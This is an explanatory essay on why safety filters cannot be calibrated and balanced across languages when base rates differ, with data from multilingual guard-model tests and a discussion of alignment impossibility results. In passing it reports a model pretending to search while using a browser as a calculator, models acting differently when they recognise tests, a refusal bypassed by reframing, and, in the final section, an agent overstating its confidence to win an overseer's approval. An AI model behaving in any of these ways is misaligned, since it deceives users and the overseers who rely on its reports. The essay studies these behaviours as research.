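
Many safety tests contain prompts chosen because they were difficult or dangerous. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried instead to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations and counted the replies in which it misbehaved. Those replies are the positive instances for a monitor that watches the model, but their rate does not measure how often users make harmful requests.

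Most of Williams and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was in forecasting how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to imperfect simulation, not to a change in what users asked, but warn that usage changes with the seasons, world events and new applications. The rate of a typical kind of misconduct varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

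Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of transcripts from real use. A model's misconduct rate in such tests may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in deployment.

Misuse can also move between groups. Because the two-language filter misses more harmful requests in B, people who want harmful help may switch to B. This would change the base rates that the developer used to evaluate the filter. If 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests in A moved to B, the base rate would fall from 50% to about 41% in A and rise from 20% to about 30% in B.

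### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Suppose the base rate of harmful requests changes between testing and deployment, but the mix of requests within each class stays the same. The filter then gives each class the same distribution of scores as before. False positive and false negative rates carry over to deployment, as do the average scores in the balance conditions, because each is measured within one class. Calibration does not carry over, because it depends on the proportion of harmful requests at each score, which changes with the base rate.

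The developer can restore calibration with a correction to the odds. In Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence in each score stays the same, and only the odds at the base rate change. If the base rate moves from m to m′, then

new odds = old odds × [m′/(1 − m′)] ÷ [m/(1 − m)].

At a base rate of 50%, the odds of harm before seeing a score are 1 to 1. At 1%, they are 1 to 99, so the correction divides the odds for every score by 99. A score of 0.5 goes from even odds to odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%. This equals the base rate because a score of 0.5 in a balanced test is not evidence for or against harm.

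| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Meaning at a 20% base rate | Meaning at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 50% |

A company can therefore meet all three conditions in testing and lose one of them on release. Suppose it tests a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in both languages. The filter scores every request 0.9 or 0.1, with error rates of 10% in each language, so the scores are calibrated and balanced. After release, the base rate stays at 50% in A but is 20% in B, where only 69% of requests scored 0.9 are harmful. If the company corrects B's scores, it restores calibration but loses balance, as the theorem requires. Harmful requests then have a lower average score in B than in A, as in the earlier example with 10% error rates.

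To apply the correction, the developer needs to know the new base rate. If the error rates have carried over, the share of requests that the filter flags reveals it:

m′ = (flagged share − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR).

However, the cases within a class often do change. HaloGuard's smaller model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% on its developers' main English benchmarks. On the English part of the multilingual benchmark, the rates were 22.1% and 0.3%. A change in base rate alone could not cause these differences. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, that caught 93% of malicious instructions hidden in other text. It also flagged 40.6% of harmless items from one dataset and 91.1% of harmless emails from another. A developer cannot determine which of these false positive rates to expect in deployment by correcting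 for base rates.

Poor calibration on new data is common. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested 13 guard models on held-out benchmarks and found that the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies ranged from 8.75 to 25.77 percentage points. Different base rates may account for some of this, but the comparison does not separate them from other causes.

### Rare harms

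The most serious kinds of misuse may be very rare. Suppose a filter handles a million requests, flagging 1% of the harmless ones and missing 10% of the harmful ones.

| | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 0.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, about half of the flagged requests are harmful. At 0.01%, a moderator has to review about 112 flagged requests to find a harmful one. The filter is equally accurate within each class in both cases, but at the lower base rate there are far more harmless requests for every harmful one.

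If these were the base rates in two languages, they would differ by less than one percentage point, but the odds of harm would differ by a factor of 101. By Chouldechova's identity, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would require the false positive rate to be 101 times as high in the language with more harmful requests. To reach a predictive value of 48% in the other language, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

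The approximate version of the 2016 theorem does not capture this conflict because it uses the absolute difference between base rates. At any tolerance of 0.01% or more, base rates of 1% and 0.01% are close enough that the theorem places no limit on the filter's errors. A specification for rare harms should therefore use the ratio of the odds, or the ratio of the base rates, which is nearly the same when both rates are small.

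Weak filters do even worse. If 1% of requests were harmful in both English and Hindi, and HaloGuard's smaller model kept its error rates from the multilingual benchmark, about 4% of its English flags and about 1% of its Hindi flags would be correct. These figures are probably too low, because ordinary harmless requests are easier to classify than many of those in a safety benchmark. Even so, a false positive rate that looks tolerable in a balanced test may be unacceptable in use.

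A second filter can help because the first one raises the base rate. When 0.01% of all requests are harmful, 0.9% of those flagged by the first filter are harmful. If a second filter with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would flag 81 harmful and about 100 harmless requests for every million original requests. The predictive value would rise to 45%, but the two filters together would miss 19% of harmful requests instead of 10%. Filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

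Rare harms are also hard to count. At a base rate of 0.01%, the filter in the table flags 1.009% of all requests. With no harmful requests, it would flag 1%. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the estimated false positive rate is enough to hide the difference, so the formula for the new base rate is useless here. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias.

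### Base rates that respond to the system

So far we have assumed that a developer can measure the base rate but not control it. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) consider people who decide whether to break a rule based partly on what will happen if a system flags them. An institution that sets the consequences, such as a fine, can then influence the base rate.

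In their model, keeping the rule has a private cost, c, which varies from person to person. It is negative for people who would keep the rule anyway. The system passes a rule-keeper with probability T and a rule-breaker with a lower probability, F. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is after passing than after being flagged. Keeping the rule increases the expected benefit by r(T − F), so a person keeps it if

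c ≤ r(T − F).

Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always give two groups equal error rates and equal predictive values by choosing both the system and the stakes. The institution first adds randomness to the decisions until T and F are the same in both groups. It then raises the stakes for the group in which fewer people keep the rule until the base rates are equal, so both groups have the same proportions of each kind of correct and incorrect decision. Unlike a constant score, these decisions provide some information about who broke the rule, but it may not be much, because the system in the proof passes half of all rule-breakers. Penn and Patty use this method to show that a solution exists, not to recommend it as a design.

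The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences in different groups. In one of their examples, the cost of keeping the rule is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. With no stakes, 50% of the advantaged group and 16% of the disadvantaged group keep the rule. Setting the stakes at 1/(T − F) for the disadvantaged group alone raises its rate to 50% as well. If the system makes each kind of error 10% of the time, T − F is 0.8 and the stakes are 1.25 units. A flag then carries a penalty of 1.25 units for members of the disadvantaged group and no penalty for members of the other group. The institution could also impose stakes on the advantaged group, but those for the disadvantaged group would still have to be higher.

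Equalising the base rates requires unequal stakes when costs are higher throughout one group, meaning that at every cost level a smaller share of that group falls below it. Otherwise, equal stakes can work. If costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 in one group and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the other, stakes of 2/(T − F) lead 84% of each group to keep the rule. But if the second group's average is −1 instead, the only equal stakes that equalise the base rates reward rule-breaking. The rates then match only because compliance falls to 16% in both groups, from 50% and 84% with no stakes.

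Penn and Patty restrict their model to conduct that people can choose in anticipation of the decision, such as paying taxes. They exclude medical diagnoses and other facts that people cannot change in response to it. An age check is therefore outside the model, because no penalty changes a user's age. A penalty might discourage children from attempting the check, which would change the base rate among the people who take it without changing whether anyone complies.

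Some misuse of AI does fit the model. A person tempted to ask a chatbot for help harassing someone might decide against it if a flag could get their account suspended. To equalise the base rates of the two-language filter, the company could impose longer suspensions in A until only a fifth of requests there were harmful. If it also equalised the error rates, the predictive values would be equal too, but a harmless user whom the filter wrongly flagged would lose access for longer in A than in B.

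The method is less promising against determined attackers. They can open new accounts or use a model whose weights are public. When the groups are languages, they can translate their requests into the one with the lighter penalty, which violates Penn and Patty's assumption that people cannot change groups. Other attackers may disguise a harmful request instead of abandoning it. Penn and Patty make the general point that such manipulation changes the evidence available to the classifier but not the base rate. For the rarest harms, a company would also struggle to tell whether new penalties had equalised the base rates, since it might see only a few cases in either group.

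## Imperfect prediction in learned systems

Perfect prediction is the theorem's other exception. Kleinberg and colleagues state it as a property of the available information, but the proof showed that, if base rates differ, the score itself must also be perfect to satisfy all the criteria. A company whose filter makes mistakes can therefore face the conflict even when its problem allows perfect prediction.

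### Problems that allow perfect prediction

A written content policy can create such a problem. Suppose a policy defines a request as harmful if it asks how to make any chemical on a published list. The policy's text then determines the correct label, and a chemist with enough time could label every request correctly. A learned filter may still miss a request that uses an obscure trade name, or flag one about a harmless chemical with a similar name.

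Perfect prediction may no longer be possible once the filter has turned the text into a score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model also describes adjustments to the output of an existing risk tool, in which case the feature vector is the score itself. If nine in ten requests with a score of 0.9 are harmful, nobody who sees only the score can tell which ones. New thresholds and corrections for each language cannot restore the lost information, so the company has to go back to the text.

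A single missed request rules out the exact exception, but the resulting violations may be tiny. By the accounting identity, their weighted total shrinks in proportion to the mean squared error. It therefore matters how far a filter is from perfect and whether anything can be done about its remaining errors.

### Facts missing from the input

Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same words, and 3 of them mean harm. If the label depends on intent, the best score based on the words alone is 0.03 for every sender. A score of 0 would treat the three as harmless, and a score of 1 would treat the other 97 as dangerous. A larger model has the same limit, because nothing in its input distinguishes the senders.

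Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send it to a 13-year-old to isolate the child, and an older sibling might send it about a surprise present. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so nobody has measured how often filters misclassify them.

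Requests to chatbots raise the same difficulty. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which examines how users react to refusals, pairs queries with harmless and malicious motives. Its instructions to annotators include a category for ambiguous requests, which a reader could reasonably interpret either way. This category describes such requests more accurately than a forced choice between the two readings, but the chatbot still has to answer or refuse.

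The company could give the filter more context, such as earlier messages or the history of the account. This may separate some of the three from the 97, but it would reduce privacy, since the filter would have to analyse more ordinary private conversation. Alternatively, the company could change the definition of harm. If a request counts as harmful whenever a full answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands, all 100 requests have the same label and a filter can predict it perfectly. But if the filter then blocks them all, the 97 harmless users are no better off, because their requests are still blocked even though the company no longer counts those blocks as errors.

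### Contested labels

Detailed guidelines do not always settle a label either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes two annotators who independently applied the same written guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a set chosen as safe, but disagreed on 163 posts in a set that had drawn moderation and on 120 in a set of "near-moderated" posts, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. A third annotator decided these cases.

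Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of such disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- Annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for example by judging a whole conversation when the instructions ask only about the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality control can help.
- The policy is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote some. The developer can clarify the wording.
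- Annotators have different values. The developer then has to decide how to take their views into account.

Ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose view prevails. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but doesn't show which problem caused the disagreement.

A label that depends on who assigns it affects a filter in the same way as a missing fact. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish safety filter whose developers assign a text to a harmful category if at least 60% of annotators do. Suppose exactly 60% of all potential annotators would call a text hateful. A random panel of five would reach the threshold about 68% of the time, so the same text could receive either label, and the best score a filter could give it would be 0.68.

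A company can avoid this by fixing one official label for each text. A filter that predicted every official label correctly would meet all three conditions, but only relative to those labels. According to *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, the majority label is not a valid reference point for measuring calibration when annotators disagree. For example, if 60% of annotators consider each text in a group harmful, a score of 0.6 matches that share but looks underconfident against the majority label. A specification should therefore state whether a score predicts the official label or the share of people who would agree with that label.

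Official labels can also be unfair to a group. Sabadin and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. A filter that perfectly reproduced the labels of annotators who weren't told about the dialect would repeat their mistakes.

Sending cases to human reviewers when a model is uncertain may not catch the cases people dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be highest where people disagree most. Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language may then never reach a reviewer.

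### Limited data or skill

The remaining errors occur when the input contains enough information and the label is clear, but the filter fails to use that information. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 leading open models that choose between fixed options and give a probability for each. On matched items, every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English. The average loss ranged from 1.6 percentage points in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. On human-translated toxicity items, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

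Tamil training data helped some models. When Du and colleagues replaced 2,000 of 24,000 English training items with Tamil ones, the Tamil loss of a model built on Qwen3.8 fell from 19.6 points to 13.9. With 8,000 Tamil items, the loss was still 11.9. Models built on Gemma 4 lost only about 4 points in Tamil before this training, and the Tamil data made no clear difference to them. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing a different base model than by collecting more examples.

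Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models on harmful prompts in ten languages. In 22 of them, including all those from the Grok and DeepSeek families, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. The test measured the models' own refusals, not the accuracy of a separate filter.

Some apparent failures in that test were due to flawed prompts. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, although the dataset presents them all as attacks. A model that answers such a prompt has not necessarily made a mistake.

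More capable models can reduce errors due to limited skill and may apply a complicated policy more consistently. They can also use context better if the company supplies it. But they cannot recover a motive if the input contains no evidence of it, and greater accuracy does not settle whose values should determine a label.

Even the most capable models still make errors. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and refused harmless ones less often than most recent models. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but in Anthropic's tests it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results concern the models' answers rather than risk scores, but they suggest that a newer model may not be better on both kinds of error.

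### A test in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston examined in more detail how errors differ between languages, in a test published in October 2026. They ran five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the safety model Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter moderation model trained in 17 languages. The test languages were English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The Hindi was in Latin script, as it often is in informal writing online.

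The cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, public test suites that native speakers wrote or checked. One set contained harmless statements that look like hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The other contained implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A system that relies on vocabulary should tend to flag too much of the first set and miss too much of the second.

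| System | Harmless cases flagged: nine languages | Arabic | Hindi | Implicit hate missed: nine languages | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 14–53% | 4% | 0% | 54–85% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% | 44% | 58% | 19–54% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 40–50% | 43% | 23% | 15–42% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 23–31% | 29% | 20% | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
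| PolyGuard | 59–65% | 69% | 57% | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |

The columns for nine languages give the range across all the languages except Arabic and Hindi. No system kept both error rates below 20% in any language.

These rates depend on where each system sets its threshold. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold had very different effects in the two languages. Sabadin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above harmless cases, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

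They compared this with individual native-speaking annotators' balanced accuracy on the same cases, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the two measures are equal.

| | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
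| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaking annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The systems did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The two larger safety models were much better than the small one in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi. The gap in ranking quality between the best and worst language rose from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. The annotators' results show that the Arabic and Hindi cases were not impossible to judge, so that cannot explain the lack of improvement. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include both, so a complete lack of training data cannot explain its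 results either.

PolyGuard also flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more implicit hate there than in any language except Hindi. Changing the threshold for Arabic would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. To reduce both, a developer would have to make the model better at distinguishing harmless cases from implicit hate.

Some differences between languages would appear by chance even if a system were equally accurate in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that chance would produce a gap of about 23 points in missed hate between the best and worst language for the larger Qwen3Guard, but the actual gap was 69 points. The gaps in harmless cases flagged were no larger than expected by chance for either of the larger models.

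The test has several other limits:

- It covers only hate speech, and many of the cases come from templates. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate.
- The three safety models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad policy, so this was not their intended task.
- The cases are not translations of one another, and the harmless and hateful cases are not matched pairs. Some of the differences may come from the cases.
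- HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the learned systems may have trained on parts of it. This would make them look better than they are.
- None of the eleven languages has very little training data, so the gaps for less-resourced languages could be larger.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour rather than vocabulary. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and the results do not show that its approach would do better.

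### Calibration of moderation models

Hu measured calibration directly for moderation in English with *Safety-Flag*, published in September 2026, which Sabadin and colleagues did not do. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups decisions by the model's stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. All six general-purpose models Hu tested were overconfident, with errors from 13 to 37 percentage points. On a slightly narrower set of items, four dedicated safety models had errors of 8 to 18 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the general-purpose models. But two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items.

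Calibration error averaged over all items can hide large differences between classes. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones, because the model confidently flagged most items in both classes.

Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, to cut the six models' overall calibration errors by factors of 2.8 to 6, to between 4 and 12 points. With a constant of 9, roughly what Llama-3.1-8B needed, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The scaling changed no decision at a threshold of 0.5, because every score stayed on the same side. It also kept the scores in the same order, so they separated harmful items from harmless ones no better than before. Developers can often improve calibration easily in this way, but this does not bring perfect prediction much closer.

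The six models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are far less capable than today's best. The test also did not break down results by user group, so it cannot show whether the models are calibrated within each group.

Du and colleagues' results show why that breakdown matters. For each of 25 models, they chose a confidence threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. The same threshold gave only 90% accuracy in Tamil, which doubled the error rate. On safety tasks, average accuracy was 4.3 points lower outside English than in English, but confidence was only 1.3 points lower.

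Separate temperature scaling for each language, using 500 labelled items, reduced the average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Applying the English correction everywhere made the models underconfident instead. The separate corrections could not fix the models' poorer ranking of right and wrong answers in Tamil.

Du and colleagues compared models' scores on identical items translated by people and by a language model. In all 23 comparisons, models scored higher on the language model's translations. A company that tests a filter only on machine translations may therefore underestimate the filter's errors.

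### Unequal accuracy at equal base rates

Suppose a company has corrected its scores so that they are calibrated in two languages, and that 20% of requests are harmful in both. The equation from the proof, (1 − m)x + my = m, becomes 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, or

y = 1 − 4x.

Here x is the average score of harmless requests and y is the average score of harmful ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones four to one, so each 0.01 increase in x lowers y by 0.04. The table shows a strong and a weak filter on this line.

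| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmless requests, x | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average score of harmful requests, y | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If the company uses the strong filter in one language and the weak filter in the other, both balance conditions fail even though the base rates are equal.

When base rates are equal, the gaps in calibrated scores always have opposite signs, because a lower y requires a higher x. So if the company finds that calibrated scores average higher in one language for both harmless and harmful requests, the base rates must differ. Gaps with opposite signs don't show that the base rates are equal, since they can also occur when the rates differ.

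If the company improved the weak filter until harmful requests averaged 0.8, harmless requests would average 0.05, as in the first language, and all three conditions would hold without perfect prediction. This would help users of the second language. The method of Pleiss and colleagues would instead withhold information from the strong filter, which would help nobody.

A more capable model may not improve the weak filter. If a new model mainly helps in the language where the filter is already strong, as the larger models did in Sabadin and colleagues' test, both gaps will grow.

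## Conflicts between broader safety objectives

The 2016 theorem does not apply to broad aims such as helpfulness and honesty, because these aims involve no comparison between groups. Several authors nonetheless list it with impossibility results about ethics and the control of AI, and draw general lessons for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

### What one theorem can show about others

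Eckersley (2019) mentions the fairness theorem only once in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, when noting that research on fair decisions had begun to produce impossibility results. The paper is mainly about population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of wellbeing. Eckersley attributes that field's impossibility theorems to competing objectives, such as raising total wellbeing, raising average wellbeing and avoiding suffering, and expects similar problems with almost any competing objectives, including freedom, knowledge and fairness. On this view, most known theorems concern wellbeing only because it has been studied mathematically for more than a century.

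*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts about 40 results into five categories. It lists the fairness theorem as a proven "tradeoff", along with Arrow's theorem on voting, the theorems of population ethics and Eckersley's results. In each case, no option is best on every criterion, though the causes may be unrelated. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely, or rest on unstated assumptions.

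The main lesson for safety in "Impossibility Results in AI: A Survey" is that nobody can guarantee it with complete certainty. This lesson rests on theorems about the limits of logical deduction, not on the fairness theorem. The survey adds that impossibility results are much less strict once we accept uncertainty. The fairness theorem is an exception because it is already about probabilities. When base rates differ, its criteria conflict unless prediction is certain.

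In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) counts results on calibration and fairness among the known limits of AI and concludes, "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." This is only half true of the 2016 theorem, from which a developer learns which combination of criteria to avoid, but not which criterion to give up. Guo's own theorems also show how hard it is to reason from one limit to another. Of the six possible pairings among the thesis's four areas, Guo proved a combined result for one, met an obstruction in another and left four open.

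*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes an "Alignment Trilemma" between improving a measured target, choosing a target that reflects what people want, and keeping the improvement in new conditions. Despite its name, the trilemma is not a theorem. The paper offers it as a checklist for engineers and notes that one method may improve all three objectives.

Eckersley's expectation is a good reason to look for conflicts, but not evidence of any particular one. The proof of the 2016 theorem relies on base rates and average scores, and nothing in it could represent helpfulness or human control. Even small changes to the theorem's criteria can remove the conflict, such as capping errors instead of equalising them. Showing that two other objectives conflict requires defining them and giving a separate proof.

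*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness. It begins with an experiment on Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker, the model listed tactics to watch for. A user with bad intentions could get the list by making the second request.

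In one model, a defender and an attacker with limited computing power play a zero-sum game, and an AI with more computing power gives advice that both can read. If this advice always lets the defender work out an optimal strategy, it does the same for the attacker, because in almost all such games anyone who knows one side's optimal strategy can find the other's by solving linear equations. The AI can avoid the conflict by advising only the defender, but then it has to know who is asking.

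Mattsson and colleagues find that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when the players lack computing power, but not always when they have enough computing power and lack some relevant fact. In some of these latter games, the AI can reveal only part of what it knows and so help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker.

### Cyclic preferences and uncertain objectives

Eckersley's theorems concern systems that rank outcomes from better to worse. They build on several results, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Four invented populations can illustrate his result. In this example, a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 means a life barely worth living.

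- P has 1,000 people, all with a welfare of 100.
- Q has the same 1,000 people with a welfare of 101, plus a much larger group with a welfare of 1.
- R has as many people as Q, all with a welfare of 2.
- S has as many people as Q, all with a welfare of 3.

Arrhenius's theorem uses four principles, each of which many people find hard to reject:

- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse. Q is therefore at least as good as P.
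- Equality can justify a loss to a well-off minority if enough worse-off people gain. If the added group is large enough, R is at least as good as Q.
- Between two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everyone has higher welfare is better. S is therefore better than R.
- Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If P is such a population, it is at least as good as S.

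Together these make S better than R, R at least as good as Q, Q at least as good as P, and P at least as good as S. S would then have to be better than itself, so no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four principles, whether a designer writes the ranking or a system learns it from human feedback.

Eckersley proposes that the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving only P and S unranked would not be enough, because the other three principles would still make S better than P, by way of R and Q. Eckersley proves that any cycle of this kind requires the system to leave at least two of the principles uncertain. For example, it could decline to compare P with S and also Q with R. It would still rank S above R, and Q at least as high as P, but no chain of comparisons would connect the two pairs.

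A second version uses probabilities, so the system might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 100%. At least one of them must therefore be 25% or more. For a cycle of n principles, at least one must be 1/n or more.

The system must still act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, and concedes that none of these is ideal. If the system assigns each option a probability of being best, it could take the most probable one when that option leads by a chosen margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Some of its choices will still violate a principle, but it will not systematically sacrifice the same one.

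Many philosophers respond to these theorems by giving up a principle. Some accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so widely, and recommends that high-stakes systems never use a complete ranking. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly will not. The uncertainty theorems do not prove either conjecture.

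The fairness theorem does not fit this conversion because it contains no cycle of preferences. Each of Arrhenius's principles ranks one outcome against another, whereas calibration and balance are properties that a single filter either has or lacks. If a company were unsure whether it preferred a calibrated filter or a balanced one, its indecision would not change either filter's scores. The company could also rank every possible filter without contradiction, for example by putting calibration first and using balance to break ties. The theorem only means that, when base rates differ, no imperfect filter has all three properties.

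### Overstated confidence

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an incentive problem. An AI agent, such as one that edits software, chooses an action and reports how confident it is that the action will succeed. An overseer, which may be a person or a program, uses this report to decide whether to approve the action. The agent's payoff is

V = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

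Here p is the true probability of success, which the agent knows and the overseer does not, and r is the probability of success that the agent reports. S is a score that is highest when r equals p, q(r) is the probability of approval given r, and R is the reward for the task. The weights on calibration and autonomy are w_C and w_A. A common choice for S is −(r − p)², the negative squared error of the report.

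Suppose the overseer approves any action with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, and let R = w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.1. If an action's true chance of success is below 0.8, an honest report scores zero, because the agent incurs no penalty but cannot act. Reporting exactly 0.8 gets approval with the smallest penalty.

| True chance of success | Payoff for an honest report | Payoff for reporting 0.8 |
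|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 |

With an approval threshold r_min, the agent gains by overstating an action's chance of success whenever w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)². In this example, it gains by reporting 0.8 for every action whose true chance of success is between about 0.48 and 0.8. A larger weight on calibration narrows this range but never eliminates it, because the penalty is tiny when the true chance is just below the threshold.

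Training that raises the payoff can favour overstated reports even if the agent never represents p or plans to deceive anyone. But training that explores only small changes may not find the overstatements that raise the payoff. In the example, raising a report from 0.6 to 0.65 incurs a penalty without gaining approval.

The trilemma is that an agent cannot have all three of the following:

- maximum helpfulness, which means always choosing the action with the highest reward;
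- exact calibration, which means always reporting the true probability of success;
- full autonomy, which means always getting approval.

The main assumption is that, for some tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the threshold. The proof follows almost immediately, because an agent that chooses this action and reports honestly falls short of the threshold. This step doesn't need the payoff formula, but the formula explains why an agent would give up honesty instead of autonomy. With a fixed threshold, an agent can have any two of autonomy, honesty and the most rewarding action. It can ask permission when unsure, overstate its confidence, or choose a safer but less useful action, if one exists.

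The trilemma uses a stricter kind of calibration than the fairness theorem does. An agent could meet the fairness theorem's weaker requirement by reporting its average success rate for every task. If that average were above the approval threshold, the overseer would approve everything and the conflict would disappear. But the reports wouldn't help the overseer decide which actions to approve, so Lovén and colleagues require accuracy on each task.

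An overseer who knows the weights can compensate by raising the threshold. With the weights above, a threshold of about 0.92 limits approvals to actions with at least a 60% chance of success, if the agent always maximizes its reward. The approvals would then be correct, but the agent would report 0.92 for every action with a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.92, so many of its reports would be too high. To limit approvals to actions with at least an 80% chance, the threshold would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

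#### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, without training it. The model answered each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming many times. They calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. A program with access to the correct answers then chose the candidate with the highest payoff, which combined a squared penalty for misplaced confidence with a bonus for reaching the confidence threshold. They varied the number of candidates from 1 to 32, the weight on autonomy from zero to four times the weight on calibration, and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. With five random seeds, this gave 540 configurations.

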